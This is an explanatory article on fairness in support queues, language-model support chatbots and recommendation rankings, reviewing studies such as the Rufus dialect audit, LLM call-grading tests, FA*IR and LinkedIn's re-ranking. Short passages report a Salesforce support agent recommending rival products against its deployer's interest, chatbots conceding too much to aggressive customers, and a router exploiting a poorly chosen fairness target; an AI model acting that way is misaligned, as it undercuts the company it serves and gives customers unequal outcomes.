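Reordering a queue mostly redistributes the waiting. Under Leonard Kleinrock's conservation law, the average waits of all classes, each weighted by the share of the agent's time that the class takes up, add up to the same total whatever the order. The law holds as long as the agent never sits idle while someone is waiting and the order does not depend on how long each case will take. In the example, the average wait is always 24 minutes, so shortening B's average wait by a minute lengthens A's by a minute.

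Some useful rules fall between the two extremes. In one of Kleinrock's, cases gain rank as they wait, and priority cases gain it faster. If they gain it twice as fast, a priority case that has waited 10 minutes ranks equally with an ordinary case that has waited 20.

| Average wait in minutes | Priority cases | Ordinary cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
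| Strict priority | 8 | 40 | 17.6 | 30.4 |
| Priority cases gain rank twice as fast | 18 | 30 | 21.6 | 26.4 |
| Strict priority, agent handles 11 cases an hour | 6.2 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 17.9 |

The last row shows that a 10% faster agent nearly halves the gap and shortens the wait for both groups. Changing the order of service cannot shorten both waits. If more than 10 cases an hour arrived, the ordinary queue would grow without limit. At 11 arrivals an hour, priority customers would still wait only about 13 minutes, so a manager who watched only their waits might not notice the growing queue.

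*Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran, 2018) proves that several such rules, each adjusted by a single number, can produce every possible pair of average waits when one agent serves two classes. The result holds under the same conditions as the conservation law. A trained router therefore cannot improve on these rules for those two averages unless it predicts how long cases will take.

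Predicting how long each case will take can cut the average wait, because short cases can go first, but it may also hurt a group whose cases tend to be long. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) simulates a standard optimized scheduling policy with two groups, one of which has longer jobs and tighter deadlines. The policy serves the groups unequally, though the bias shrinks as the number of servers grows. At the refund desk, cases from second-language writers might take longer because the agent has to ask more questions.

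### Measuring fairness in a queue

Average waits miss much of what people mean by a fair queue. In the example, serving the *last* arrival first also gives everyone an average wait of 24 minutes, but few people would call it fair. *Dynamic Market Design* (2026) notes that waits vary least under first come, first served. Gupta and colleagues show that this rule also minimizes the average wait of whichever class waits longest, which is one way of giving priority to the worst off.

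Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008), in *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, start from the principle that everyone present at a given moment deserves an equal share of the service. They define a customer's discrimination as the service received minus that fair share, added up over the whole visit. Suppose two customers arrive together and each needs one hour of service. In the first hour each deserves half an hour, but one gets the full hour and the other gets none, so their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. In the second hour the remaining customer is alone and gets the fair share, so the scores do not change. Scores always average zero across all customers, and Raz and colleagues measure a queue's unfairness by how widely the scores vary.

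If one of the two customers always comes from A and the other from B, and the agent alternates which group it serves first, both groups average zero. Yet the agent treats every customer better or worse than the principle allows. Equal group averages can also hide unequal refunds for similar claims, and a low score for the whole queue can hide bad treatment of a small group.

The measure also supports serving short cases early on grounds of fairness. Someone with a one-minute question who waits behind a half-hour dispute gives up a large fair share and gets very little service. Raz and colleagues prove that any order that ignores the length of cases favours the long ones. In many, but not all, of their numerical examples, serving short cases first was fairer than first come, first served. Giving priority to short cases seems right when someone has a quick question about a delivery date, but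 less so when another customer's case is long only because they struggle with the language.

Routing also affects staff. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) compares sending each case to the fastest free agent with sending it to the agent who has been idle longest. The second rule is fairer to staff because the first gives the fastest agents the fewest breaks.

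### Priority for valuable customers

Call centres have long been able to recognize a caller's number and look up what the customer is worth. Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2018), in *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service*, describe value-based routing as a known practice that software vendors promote. NPR's *Your Lifetime Value Score* (2018) reports that companies across the economy use customer lifetime value scores, which could determine how long people spend on hold and what discounts they get. These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how many companies use a score to set wait times.

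There is better evidence on a related kind of customer value, the size of a customer's online following. Gunarathne and colleagues analysed more than three million tweets to seven US airlines from September 2014 to May 2015, including about 174,000 initial complaints. Customers with more followers were more likely to get a reply, and got it faster. This could be company policy, but agents may also do it unprompted because they fear that a complaint will spread. No airline had publicly acknowledged ranking customers this way.

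The business case for prioritizing customers who spend more is stronger than the case for prioritizing those with more followers. Gunarathne and colleagues cite a survey of 310 firms in which prioritizing customers raised average profitability and did not damage relations with the lowest tier. In their own survey of customers who had complained, they found no evidence that those with more influence on Twitter spent more with the airline. Another study they cite found that customers who received preferential treatment were more satisfied, but thought it was as unjust as customers who did not receive it.

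A value score can produce the 70% and 30% figures in the waiting example without anyone intending it. If first-language customers have been buying from the shop for longer, they will have higher scores. Longer waits may then drive some of group B away, which lowers the group's scores further. A shop that wants to reward loyalty could instead offer discounts or free delivery, which would not make anyone else wait longer.

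In its guide for companies, Twitter proposed a test for any priority rule, which Gunarathne and colleagues quote: "If these criteria became public, would they embarrass you?" Twitter warned that journalists could work out the criteria by sending messages from different accounts. Keeping a score secret gives a company little protection if outsiders can measure how long different accounts wait.

### A cap on waiting or a trained router

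A shop that finds a gap between its customer groups could cap the waiting time. Cities do something similar with service level agreements, in which they promise to handle a given share of requests within a given time. For example, San Francisco and Philadelphia aim to repair 90% of potholes within three days. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, value such promises because they are transparent and outsiders can audit them.

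But setting a cap does not add the capacity needed to meet it. New York promises to respond to illegal tree damage within 8 days and to hazardous trees within 14. Liu and Garg found that the city missed many of these deadlines, never inspected some of the trees, and generally reached the hazards sooner even though their deadline was longer. In the support example, about 11% of customers wait more than an hour even under first come, first served, compared with about 4% if the agent handles 11 cases an hour.

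The shop can still use the cap to set the order, by moving any ordinary case to the priority queue after, say, 45 minutes. This protects the people who wait longest in both groups, but it does not equalize the groups' average waits, and it makes urgent cases wait longer at the busiest times. A customer whose kettle gives electric shocks should probably still be served first, whatever the cap.

The alternative is a router trained to keep the average weighted wait low, with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average waits. Suppose a minute's wait is three times as bad for a priority case as for an ordinary one. The average weighted wait is then 32 under strict priority (0.5 × 3 × 8 + 0.5 × 40) and 48 under first come, first served. The router's behavior depends on whether it can tell the groups apart.

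If the router cannot, it can close the gap only by giving priority cases less of an advantage. Closing all 12.8 minutes adds 16 to the weighted wait, or 1.25 for each minute of the gap closed. The router therefore changes nothing if the penalty weight is below 1.25. If the weight is above 1.25, it stops prioritizing altogether, and urgent customers from both groups wait 24 minutes instead of 8.

If the router can tell the groups apart, it can close the gap without delaying any priority case. It makes A's ordinary customers wait about 61 minutes and B's about 31, so that both groups average 24. The router's own measure doesn't get worse, because ordinary cases still wait 40 minutes on average. But two customers with the same question now wait very different times because of their group, and a router that infers the group from clumsy wording would give fluent writers from B the longer wait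 meant for A.

The shop would struggle to explain this to a customer from A who has waited an hour. With a cap, the shop can tell customers when their case will move up, and they can check whether it did. But published rules are easier to game. Customers may learn to write "urgent" in every message, and a company can meet a deadline for first replies by sending automatic ones. A trained router is harder for customers to game because they cannot easily see how it sets priorities, but it can exploit a badly chosen target. For instance, if the penalty is on average waits, the router can keep the average low by having most of B's customers answered quickly while a few wait for hours.

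Limiting the gap between the groups' longest waits would address that, but it takes much more data to verify. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, compared limits that would lead to the same choice of policy if the data were unlimited. When extreme waits were common, reliably finding the best fair policy took more than three times as much data with a limit on the average of the worst 10% of waits as with a limit on the overall average. The amount of data needed also grows with the inverse square of the distance between the limit and a critical tolerance, so halving that distance requires about four times the data. By contrast, the time stamps on a single case are enough to show a breach of an individual cap.

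Optimization may be most useful for choosing the numbers in a published rule. Liu and Garg simulated tree inspections in New York and searched for better ways to divide inspectors among the boroughs and rank the types of incident. Policies tuned on 2019 data beat the city's actual decisions in later years on both efficiency and equity, partly because long delays in one borough also worsen the result for the whole city. The city could then promise the resulting response times. A support desk could likewise simulate its own queue, choose how fast ordinary cases gain priority, and publish the waits it can deliver.

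## Customer support: language models that answer customers

At many companies, a chatbot now answers customers' messages before any person reads them. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The refund model in the earlier sections only scored claims, but a support chatbot identifies what the customer wants, chooses what to do and writes the reply. It can treat people unequally at each of these steps.

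### Training, instructions and code

Training gives the model its general abilities and habits, including how well it understands different ways of writing and what tone it adopts. Most of this training happens before the shop buys the model, first on general text and then on preference data.

The shop adds written instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "ask for a photo before refusing a damage claim", and software places them before every conversation. These instructions work only because the model was trained to tend to follow instructions, though they look like fixed rules because people wrote them. Salesforce, which sells software for building support chatbots, warns developers that telling a model to "always run" a step is only a suggestion.

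Code enforces certain steps regardless of what the model produces. In a bank transfer example from Salesforce's developer guide, code checks that the customer has named both accounts and a positive amount, and compares the amount with the transfer limit. The transfer is left off the list of actions the model can choose until every check passes, so no customer can persuade the model to make the transfer before then. The model still explains the problem and the customer's options in its own words.

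| Layer | Example at the refund desk | Fairness it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Refund the price if the item arrived broken | Same recorded facts, same decision and amount | The recorded facts are wrong, or nobody foresaw the case |
| Written instructions | "If a message is unclear, ask before refusing" | Conduct that is easy to describe but hard for code to check | The model ignores them in some conversations |
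| Training | Understanding the message, choosing the tone | Equally good understanding of every group, on average | The model handles some groups' writing badly |

Because the model can ignore it, an instruction to treat everyone equally is closer to a trained objective than to a fixed fairness rule.

### From names to ways of writing

Early tests of chatbots mostly changed people's names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest, which OpenAI ran. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers had it answer the same opening message for users with different names. They compared two genders and four racial groups across six models and millions of conversations, and used another language model to rate most of the answers.

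The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality, including accuracy. For random English prompts, the rating model flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers it compared. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. This is good evidence that training can reduce one kind of unfairness without a written rule against it.

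But the test changed only the name, which is a weak signal. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses any bias that comes from differences in how groups write. Two later studies changed the writing and found larger effects.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They started with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. The researchers kept the standard American English versions and used software to rewrite them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, following grammatical patterns that linguists have documented. They then made all the questions progressively less formal by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. They entered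 the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard English versions, and typing errors widened the differences. The clearest failure occurred when questions left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus got 6 of 108 questions about a particular product wrong when they included the verb (6%), but 25 of 36 otherwise identical questions wrong when they left it out (69%). In those 25 cases it searched for other products instead of answering, so it had apparently misunderstood the request before it looked for any information.

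Some of the 36 questions are near-copies that differ only in capitals or punctuation, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent tests. A gap of more than 60 points is still very hard to attribute to chance. A more serious limit is that software wrote the dialect versions. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones, and the researchers had to regenerate some Appalachian prompts whose meaning had changed. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is evidence about text written in these dialects, which may differ from what their speakers type into a shopping app. The audit also describes Rufus only as it was in 2025.

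The researchers also built a rough copy of Rufus from a general OpenAI model and instructions that somebody had posted online as Amazon's. The copy had no product data, so they could measure only how often it was unsure. It too did worse on the minority dialects, which suggests the problem is not specific to Amazon's model. One possible cause is that developers filter text that seems harmful out of the training data. Their filters disproportionately flag text by or about minorities, so the data may contain too little of some dialects. Harvey and colleagues expect training Rufus on common patterns such as the missing verb could improve its service dramatically.

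### A model that grades the calls

Companies also use language models to grade their human staff's calls, and these grades can influence an employee's pay and promotion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, tested 18 models on transcripts of 3,000 real calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The researchers then changed details in 13 categories that should not affect the answer, and counted how often the answer flipped. The models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

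Some flips are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest flip rate, changed 1.3% of its verdicts when the transcript was unchanged and 5.4% when it was altered. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its flips may have been random.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
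| The same, plus cues such as a few words of Spanish | 9.7% |
| How polite the agent was | 6.9% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Notes from the agent's earlier coaching | 16.4% |

As with Rufus, changing the language had more effect than changing the name. However, a new name flipped no more verdicts than a change in politeness did, so part of the effect may be a general sensitivity to any change in the text. The study shows that irrelevant details affect the grades, but the flip rates alone do not show which group loses, because they count changes in both directions. If a new name turned 3% of the verdicts from yes to no and another 3% from no to yes, the two groups would pass equally often, so the model would satisfy demographic parity while failing the counterfactual test.

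The coaching notes have the largest effect in the table, and that effect is also the easiest to remove. Code can withhold the notes from the model, much as a blindness rule withholds a protected trait. The way an agent speaks has to stay in the input because it is part of the call the model grades.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to be fair. Flip rates fell for seven of them, by up to 4.2 percentage points, and rose by 0.3 points for the eighth. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell by 2.5 points, a worthwhile gain from a few sentences of instruction. Nova Pro, an Amazon model with an average flip rate of 9.9%, improved by 3.7 points but would still have flipped about one verdict in 16. Choosing the most accurate model wouldn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than one version of GPT-5 mini (83% against 81%) but flipped more often (8.5% against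 6.3%).

### How models hand out money

When a refund is not enough, or not due, support staff can often offer a credit or other goodwill payment. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested how seven models use this discretion. They built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. Another language model played the customer and revealed the story gradually. The model under test could offer up to $200. GPT-5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how the model treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was appropriate.

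The amounts depended heavily on the model. For complaints about shops, the average offer was $11 from Llama 3.3 and $42 from Qwen3-32B. The two models with the best scores, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, offered about $26, so a larger offer did not necessarily mean better service. Most models offered more for more serious complaints.

Many offers came before the model knew much about the complaint. In a timing test, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. An offer made this early depends on what the customer says in the first message. Suppose two customers each had a kettle break and had to replace it at once for an elderly parent. A fluent writer might explain all this in the first message, while someone struggling with the language might write "kettle broken" and explain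 the rest later. A model that makes an offer after one message could easily treat these as different cases.

The customer's personality also mattered. Models tended to be passive with passive customers, so the conversation made no progress, but could concede too much to aggressive ones. Neither passivity nor aggression is a protected trait. But if second-language customers are less willing to argue, a chatbot that rewards arguing will pay them less without using their language as a reason.

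Ng and colleagues tried correcting the models with written guidance and further training. Giving four models a standard procedure raised their average scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Adding examples of past cases to the procedure removed most of that gain, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the examples with the general steps. Further training helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, even more, raising its score from 2.95 to 3.58. Its average offer fell from $86 to $45, and the share of customers who gave up fell from 21% to 4%.

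So training can teach a model to spend less and serve people better on average, though even the averages varied between runs. Over five runs of the same 100 scenarios, Qwen3-32B's average offer ranged from about $58 to $71. The study didn't compare the models with human staff, and its scenarios don't include a real company's full policy, which would normally restrict the payments.

### Salesforce's scripted steps

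Salesforce has moved its product Agentforce towards coded steps. According to the company, the earlier version left every decision to the language model, so the same request could lead to different steps on different days. The new version, generally available since February 2026, lets developers write some steps as code and leave others to the model. Salesforce advises using code for any decision that code can express.

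The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which summarizes a report by The Information, quotes a Salesforce marketing executive: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking and said it was being more intentional about how it used the models.

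Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* also describes a rule that failed. The company first gave its own support agent a broad instruction to be helpful, and the agent recommended competitors' software to customers. Salesforce responded with a strict rule, "Never mention another company's product", which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest "while maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee", and reports that this worked.

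The rule was the same for everyone, but it harmed only the customers who used other companies' products. A refund rule can also harm a protected group, for instance by requiring a document that its members rarely have. The fix was a vaguer instruction, which returned the decision to the model's judgment. That seems reasonable for conversations about software, where a list of permitted sentences couldn't cover every suitable answer, but much less reasonable for deciding who gets money.

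All of this comes from Salesforce, which sells the tools it recommends. The company gives no figures for how often the agent recommended rivals before or after the change, or for how many customers the strict rule failed. The story is a believable example of an overly broad rule, but it can't show how well the replacement works.

### One refund policy in layers

The refund desk could apply both approaches by putting eligibility and amounts in code and leaving understanding and tone to training. A claim would then go through four steps:

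1. The model reads the message and identifies it as a refund request.
2. The model records what the customer reports, such as "kettle, arrived broken".
3. Code compares this with the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund and sets the amount. It doesn't receive the customer's name, first language or message.
4. The model writes the reply, and code inserts the amount.

When code decides refunds, customers with the same facts on file get the same refund, however well they write or argue. Code can also use tracking data to credit every customer whose parcel is a week late, without waiting for a request. This includes customers who would never complain and so would be missed by a model that only responds when asked.

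However, the code can treat claims equally only if they reach it. Suppose that it pays every valid claim it receives, and that the model correctly identifies 95% of the valid claims from group A and 80% of those from group B. The desk then pays 551 of the 580 valid claims from A in the refund table but only 312 of the 390 from B, although the code has made no mistakes. A customer whose message the model mistook for a product search never gets a refusal, so there is no decision to appeal.

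An auditor who examined only the coded step would see that it paid every valid claim it received from both groups, and might report perfect equal opportunity. To find the gap, the auditor has to look at conversations that never reached that step, in a sample large enough to compare the groups.

Instructing the model to ask when a message is unclear would recover some of these claims, but only where the model identifies the message as unclear. Given a question without "is", Rufus usually went ahead with the wrong task. A button labelled "My order arrived damaged" is safer because it takes the customer straight to the refund step without the model interpreting a message. If half of the misread customers used it, the desk would pay 97.5% of A's valid claims and 90% of B's, and the gap would fall from 15 points to 7.5.

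Engineers have to close the remaining gap by training the model. They can write the same claim in several dialects, measure how often the model identifies each version correctly, and train it until the rates are close. This doesn't require data on any real customer's group, but people who speak the dialects must check the test messages, as the trouble with machine-made versions in the Rufus audit shows.

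The model can also make mistakes when recording the facts. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set the value that unlocks an action, because the model may set it in one conversation and not in the next. A shop can follow this advice for the price and the delivery date, which are in its records. But only the customer can report whether the kettle arrived broken. If the model records "stopped working" instead of "arrived broken", the code will apply the wrong rule. The shop can reduce this risk by showing customers what the model has recorded and having code block any refusal until they confirm it.

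Even then, the order of the steps matters. In Agentforce, an action can display its result directly to the customer. Salesforce warns that the system then leaves the model's reasoning step immediately and skips any code due to run afterwards. If a shop put its check on refusals after such an action, the check would never run, even though it looked correct in the script.

Coded amounts also cannot cover losses that nobody listed. If a faulty kettle leaks and ruins a worktop, the code refunds only the kettle. The shop could pass such cases to staff, or let the model offer a limited extra payment. With a limit of $20, payments to two customers with the same loss could differ by up to $20. The $200 limit in Ng and colleagues' test allows a difference of up to $200. A low limit makes sense for small inconveniences, because most customers would rather have a quick answer than an exact one. For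 the worktop, the shop should have a person decide.

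## Recommendation: fair rankings by rule and by training

A marketplace can put only one kettle at the top of a list, whereas a refund desk can pay every valid claim. Moving one offer up the list pushes another down, so a ranking that is fairer to some people usually leaves others worse off.

### Who can be wronged

*A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis) names four parties with a stake in a recommendation: the user who sees it, the provider (a seller or creator), the item and the platform.

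A system can be unfair to users by giving them worse lists than other people get. List quality is usually measured by nDCG, which adds up the relevance of the items, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the best possible total. People who click and buy a lot give a model more data to learn from, so their lists tend to be better. Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024) found in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* that, on one set of online reviews, an accurate model's average nDCG was 0.084 for the most active 5% of users and 0.043 for everyone else. Equal quality for user groups requires those averages to match.

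A list can also be too narrow. If 70% of the films someone has watched are thrillers and the rest are comedies, a model may recommend ten thrillers, because each thriller is a safer guess than any comedy. A re-ranking method can restore the balance by choosing about seven thrillers and three comedies. *Bias vs Bias Dawn of Justice*, by Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, describes this method but aims instead to give different groups similar lists. Its own method pulls each user's mix of categories towards the average for people outside the user's group, so men's lists move towards women's past viewing and women's towards men's. In one test on film ratings, this cut the gap in categories between men and women by 89%, while nDCG fell only from 0.071 to 0.069. The method weakens stereotypes on average but can produce odd results for individuals. For example, a man who already watches more romances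 than most women still has his list adjusted to match what women watch.

Rankings distribute exposure among sellers and creators. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exposure in proportion to merit, equal exposure between groups, and priority for the providers with the least exposure. Merit can mean relevance to shoppers, but some researchers measure it by the size of a seller's catalogue, which would give large sellers more exposure simply because they are large.

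A change that helps one side of the market can hurt the other. When stock is limited, as with hotel rooms or concert tickets, recommending the last one to one user also takes the chance away from another. Shafiloo and colleagues point out that fairness then depends on who got what over many recommendations, so it can't be judged from a single list.

### Ten kettles

Suppose a search for "kettle" returns ten offers with relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.71, in steps of 0.01. Large sellers have the top five and small sellers the other five. The small sellers' offers are only slightly less relevant, averaging 0.73 against 0.78.

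A common assumption is that attention falls with rank according to

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first place then gets an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29, for a total of 4.54. Ranks 6 to 10 together get 1.60, or 35% of the total. So the small sellers get 46% less exposure than the large ones, although their average relevance is 6% lower.

Strict alternation, starting with a large seller, puts the small sellers at ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and gives them 44.5% of the exposure. That is still less than an equal share, and less than the 48.3% they would get in proportion to their scores. The only other alternating order starts with a small seller, and it would favour the small sellers because the first rank gets 22% of all the exposure. The marketplace could reach 48.3% on average by starting with a small seller in about 35 of every 100 searches.

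The rule suggested at the start, that small sellers must have at least three of the first ten places, would change nothing here because they already have five. A rule that counts places can therefore miss most of an exposure gap. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed formula. If attention fell more steeply, as 1/rank, the small sellers would get 22% of it in the original order and 39% under alternation. A marketplace should measure how its own shoppers behave before it sets a target.

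### A minimum at every rank

The obvious repair is to apply the minimum to every prefix of the list, meaning the first item, the first two, the first three and so on. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, published an influential early version:

1. The designers choose a target share p for the protected group and a tolerance α.
2. For each prefix, software works out how many protected items there would be if a coin toss with probability p had filled each place. A count is too low if chance alone would produce that count or a lower one with probability α or less.
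3. The software fills the list from the top. If the next place would break the minimum, it takes the best protected item. Otherwise it takes the best item left.

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the rule doesn't allow a top four without a small seller, because four fair coin tosses would all come up tails only 6.25% of the time, less than the 10% set by α. The rule requires at least one small seller by rank 4, two by rank 7 and three by rank 9. In the ranking of ten kettles, it moves one small seller up to rank 4, which raises small sellers' exposure from 35.1% to 36.7%.

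That is a tiny improvement for a rule with a target of one half. The rule only prevents lists that a statistical test would find clearly unfair, and a test on ten items can prove very little. The designers have to lower α further because testing at every rank gives a fair list many chances to fail by bad luck.

The test is more sensitive on longer lists. Zehlike and colleagues ranked the 1,000 people in the COMPAS records with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending, as if selecting them for a pardon or a shorter sentence. African Americans made up 51% of the records but 25% of the list. With p = 0.5, their share rose to 46%, and the list kept 98.6% of its nDCG. The rule never changes the order within a group, so each loss falls on an identifiable person who was overtaken by somebody with a worse score. The person with the largest loss fell 319 places.

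*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a stricter rule that LinkedIn put into its search tool for recruiters. For each search, the software finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and calculates each gender's share p. For every rank k, each gender must have at least k × p of the first k places, rounded down, and at most k × p, rounded up. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its best remaining candidate takes the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any gender still below its maximum. With shares of one half, this rule produces strict alternation on the ten kettles.

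| How the list is ordered | Small sellers' ranks | Their exposure | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 6–10 | 35.1% | 100% |
| Statistical minimum at every rank | 4, 7–10 | 36.7% | 99.97% |
| Proportional places at every rank | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 44.5% | 99.6% |
| Alternation, with a coin toss for who starts | Varies | 50% on average | 99.2% |

The last column shows each offer's relevance weighted by its exposure. The losses are small because the scores are close, which also made the original gap in exposure hard to justify.

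LinkedIn tested its rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the new rankings. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Before the change, the gender with the larger shortfall had roughly 23% fewer of the top 100 places than its share of qualified candidates would predict. Afterwards, it had about 1% fewer. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the rule for all recruiters worldwide.

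This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from a randomized test on a real product. But the reported results give only the total number of messages, so they don't show whether women received more. The rule also treats everyone who meets the search criteria as qualified, so if the criteria exclude women, the top of the list will reproduce that exclusion. Geyik and colleagues prove that the rule can always meet its minimums with up to three groups if there are enough candidates, but it can fail with four or more. For those cases, they offer a slower method that revises earlier places.

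### Both sides in one formula

Re-ranking does not have to be a fixed rule. Rahmani and colleagues' method, CP-FairRank, gives unfairness a price and looks for the lists that maximize

total relevance − λ₁ × (gap in list quality between user groups) − λ₂ × (gap in exposure between item groups)

The software adjusts each item's score for each user and then sorts the items again. Unpopular items get a bonus and popular ones a deduction. The software also adds a bonus to items that match a user's known tastes if the user is in the disadvantaged group. For users in the advantaged group, it deducts points from items that match their tastes, so this half of the user adjustment is levelling down by design.

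Averaged over eight datasets and four models, the method raised nDCG slightly, from 0.283 to 0.287, while a version that considered only items lowered it to 0.276. Correcting both sides can evidently prevent some of the loss in ranking quality that comes from correcting only one.

Some results were much worse than the average suggests. On music data from LastFM, one model served users with mainstream tastes better than others, with an nDCG of 0.078 against 0.050. After re-ranking, mainstream users had 0.011 and the others 0.056. The gap had reversed and grown, and overall quality had fallen by 15%. This still counted as a success because the fairness measure subtracts one group's figure from the other's and keeps the minus sign, so the result appears fairer the further it overshoots. Using the absolute difference would prevent this. The case also shows why a written limit is safer than a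 penalty, since a rule that "neither group may lose more than 5%" would have excluded this result.

### Training on pairs of items

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a trained objective that Google tested on a large recommender already in use. The sensitive group of concern made up about 0.2% of all items. Google knew which group an item belonged to for only a small percentage of items, so it could not use a rule that needed the group of every item in a list.

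Their criterion applies equal opportunity to rankings. Suppose a user sees two relevant items, one from each group, and clicks on one of them. The model was right if it had ranked the clicked item higher. Among clicks that led to the same amount of later engagement, it should be right equally often for both groups. The engagement condition keeps the model from promoting clickbait. Ranking the kettles by score fails this test completely, because it puts every large seller's kettle above every small seller's. The model is then always right when a shopper wants a large seller's kettle and never right when a shopper wants a small seller's. Under strict alternation, if shoppers choose among the ten at random, it is right 60% of the time for large sellers' kettles and 40% for small sellers'.

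To collect training data, Google ran an experiment on a small share of requests. It drew two relevant items at random, showed them in the second and third places in random order, and recorded any click. Google then added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the absolute correlation between the clicked item's group and the amount by which its score exceeds the other item's. If the model recognizes good items from one group more easily than from the other, the correlation moves away from zero and the loss rises.

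In comparisons across groups, the ordinary model was right 35.6% more often for items outside the sensitive group. Training with the fairness penalty reduced this advantage to 2.6%. Overall engagement did not change in most live experiments, but the sensitive group was too small to affect it much. Part of the improvement came from ranking other items less accurately, though their accuracy fell only to about the level it had when they competed with each other. Beutel and colleagues argue from this that the ordinary model had been using group membership as a shortcut. A gap in comparisons within each group remained, at 14.9% before training and 16.7% after, because the penalty did not cover it. Beutel and colleagues also say that the method does not provably achieve the fairness criterion.

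### Training on exposure

An objective can also target exposure directly, but it needs a smooth stand-in for places in the list, just as a refund objective needs one for yes-or-no decisions. One way to get this is to order the offers partly at random during training, giving those with higher scores better odds of coming first. Suppose a large and a small seller compete for two places, and the odds follow the formula that preference training uses for two replies. If the large seller's offer leads by one point, it comes first 73% of the time. The small seller's expected share of the exposure is then 44.8%, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. Because expected exposure changes smoothly with the scores, engineers can penalize a gap in exposure as they would a gap in refund rates.

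Newer methods often change how much each training example counts instead. Li and colleagues describe one that gives underexposed providers more weight during training, and another that keeps recalculating the weights to favour the worst-off provider. A third changes how often training uses each group's items as examples of what a user did *not* want.

### Clicks that feed back into rankings

Shoppers can only click on what they see, and the next model learns from those clicks. This feedback loop widens the popularity gap between large and small sellers.

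In the ten-kettle example, suppose shoppers who notice an offer click on it with a probability equal to its relevance score. In the original order, the small sellers get 50% fewer clicks than the large ones, although their offers are only 6% less relevant. A model that uses clicks to measure quality will rate the small sellers' kettles half as good and rank them lower still in searches where they might have come first.

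Strict alternation cuts the difference in clicks to 25%, so a fixed rule slows the loop but doesn't stop it. Choosing the starting group by coin toss cuts the difference to 6%, which is the true difference in relevance. Google's random pairs serve the same purpose, since neither item gets a better position on average. A marketplace can also divide each offer's clicks by its exposure, if it has measured exposure correctly and the offer appears often enough to collect some clicks.

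Trained objectives depend more than fixed rules on estimating merit correctly. If a designer penalizes rankings whose exposure is not proportional to merit, and estimates merit from raw clicks, the model will learn to preserve the exposure gap that the previous model created. A rule that bases its target on shares of qualified candidates or eligible offers does not need clicks to set that target, though it still needs them to choose the best items within each group.

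### What recent comparisons find

LinkedIn's and Google's tests are more than seven years old, and neither company tried the other's method. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FairDiverse*, put 28 methods for fairness and diversity into one software package. On data from the games platform Steam, they report that re-ranking made exposure across game categories fairer than fairness training did, but often reduced accuracy.

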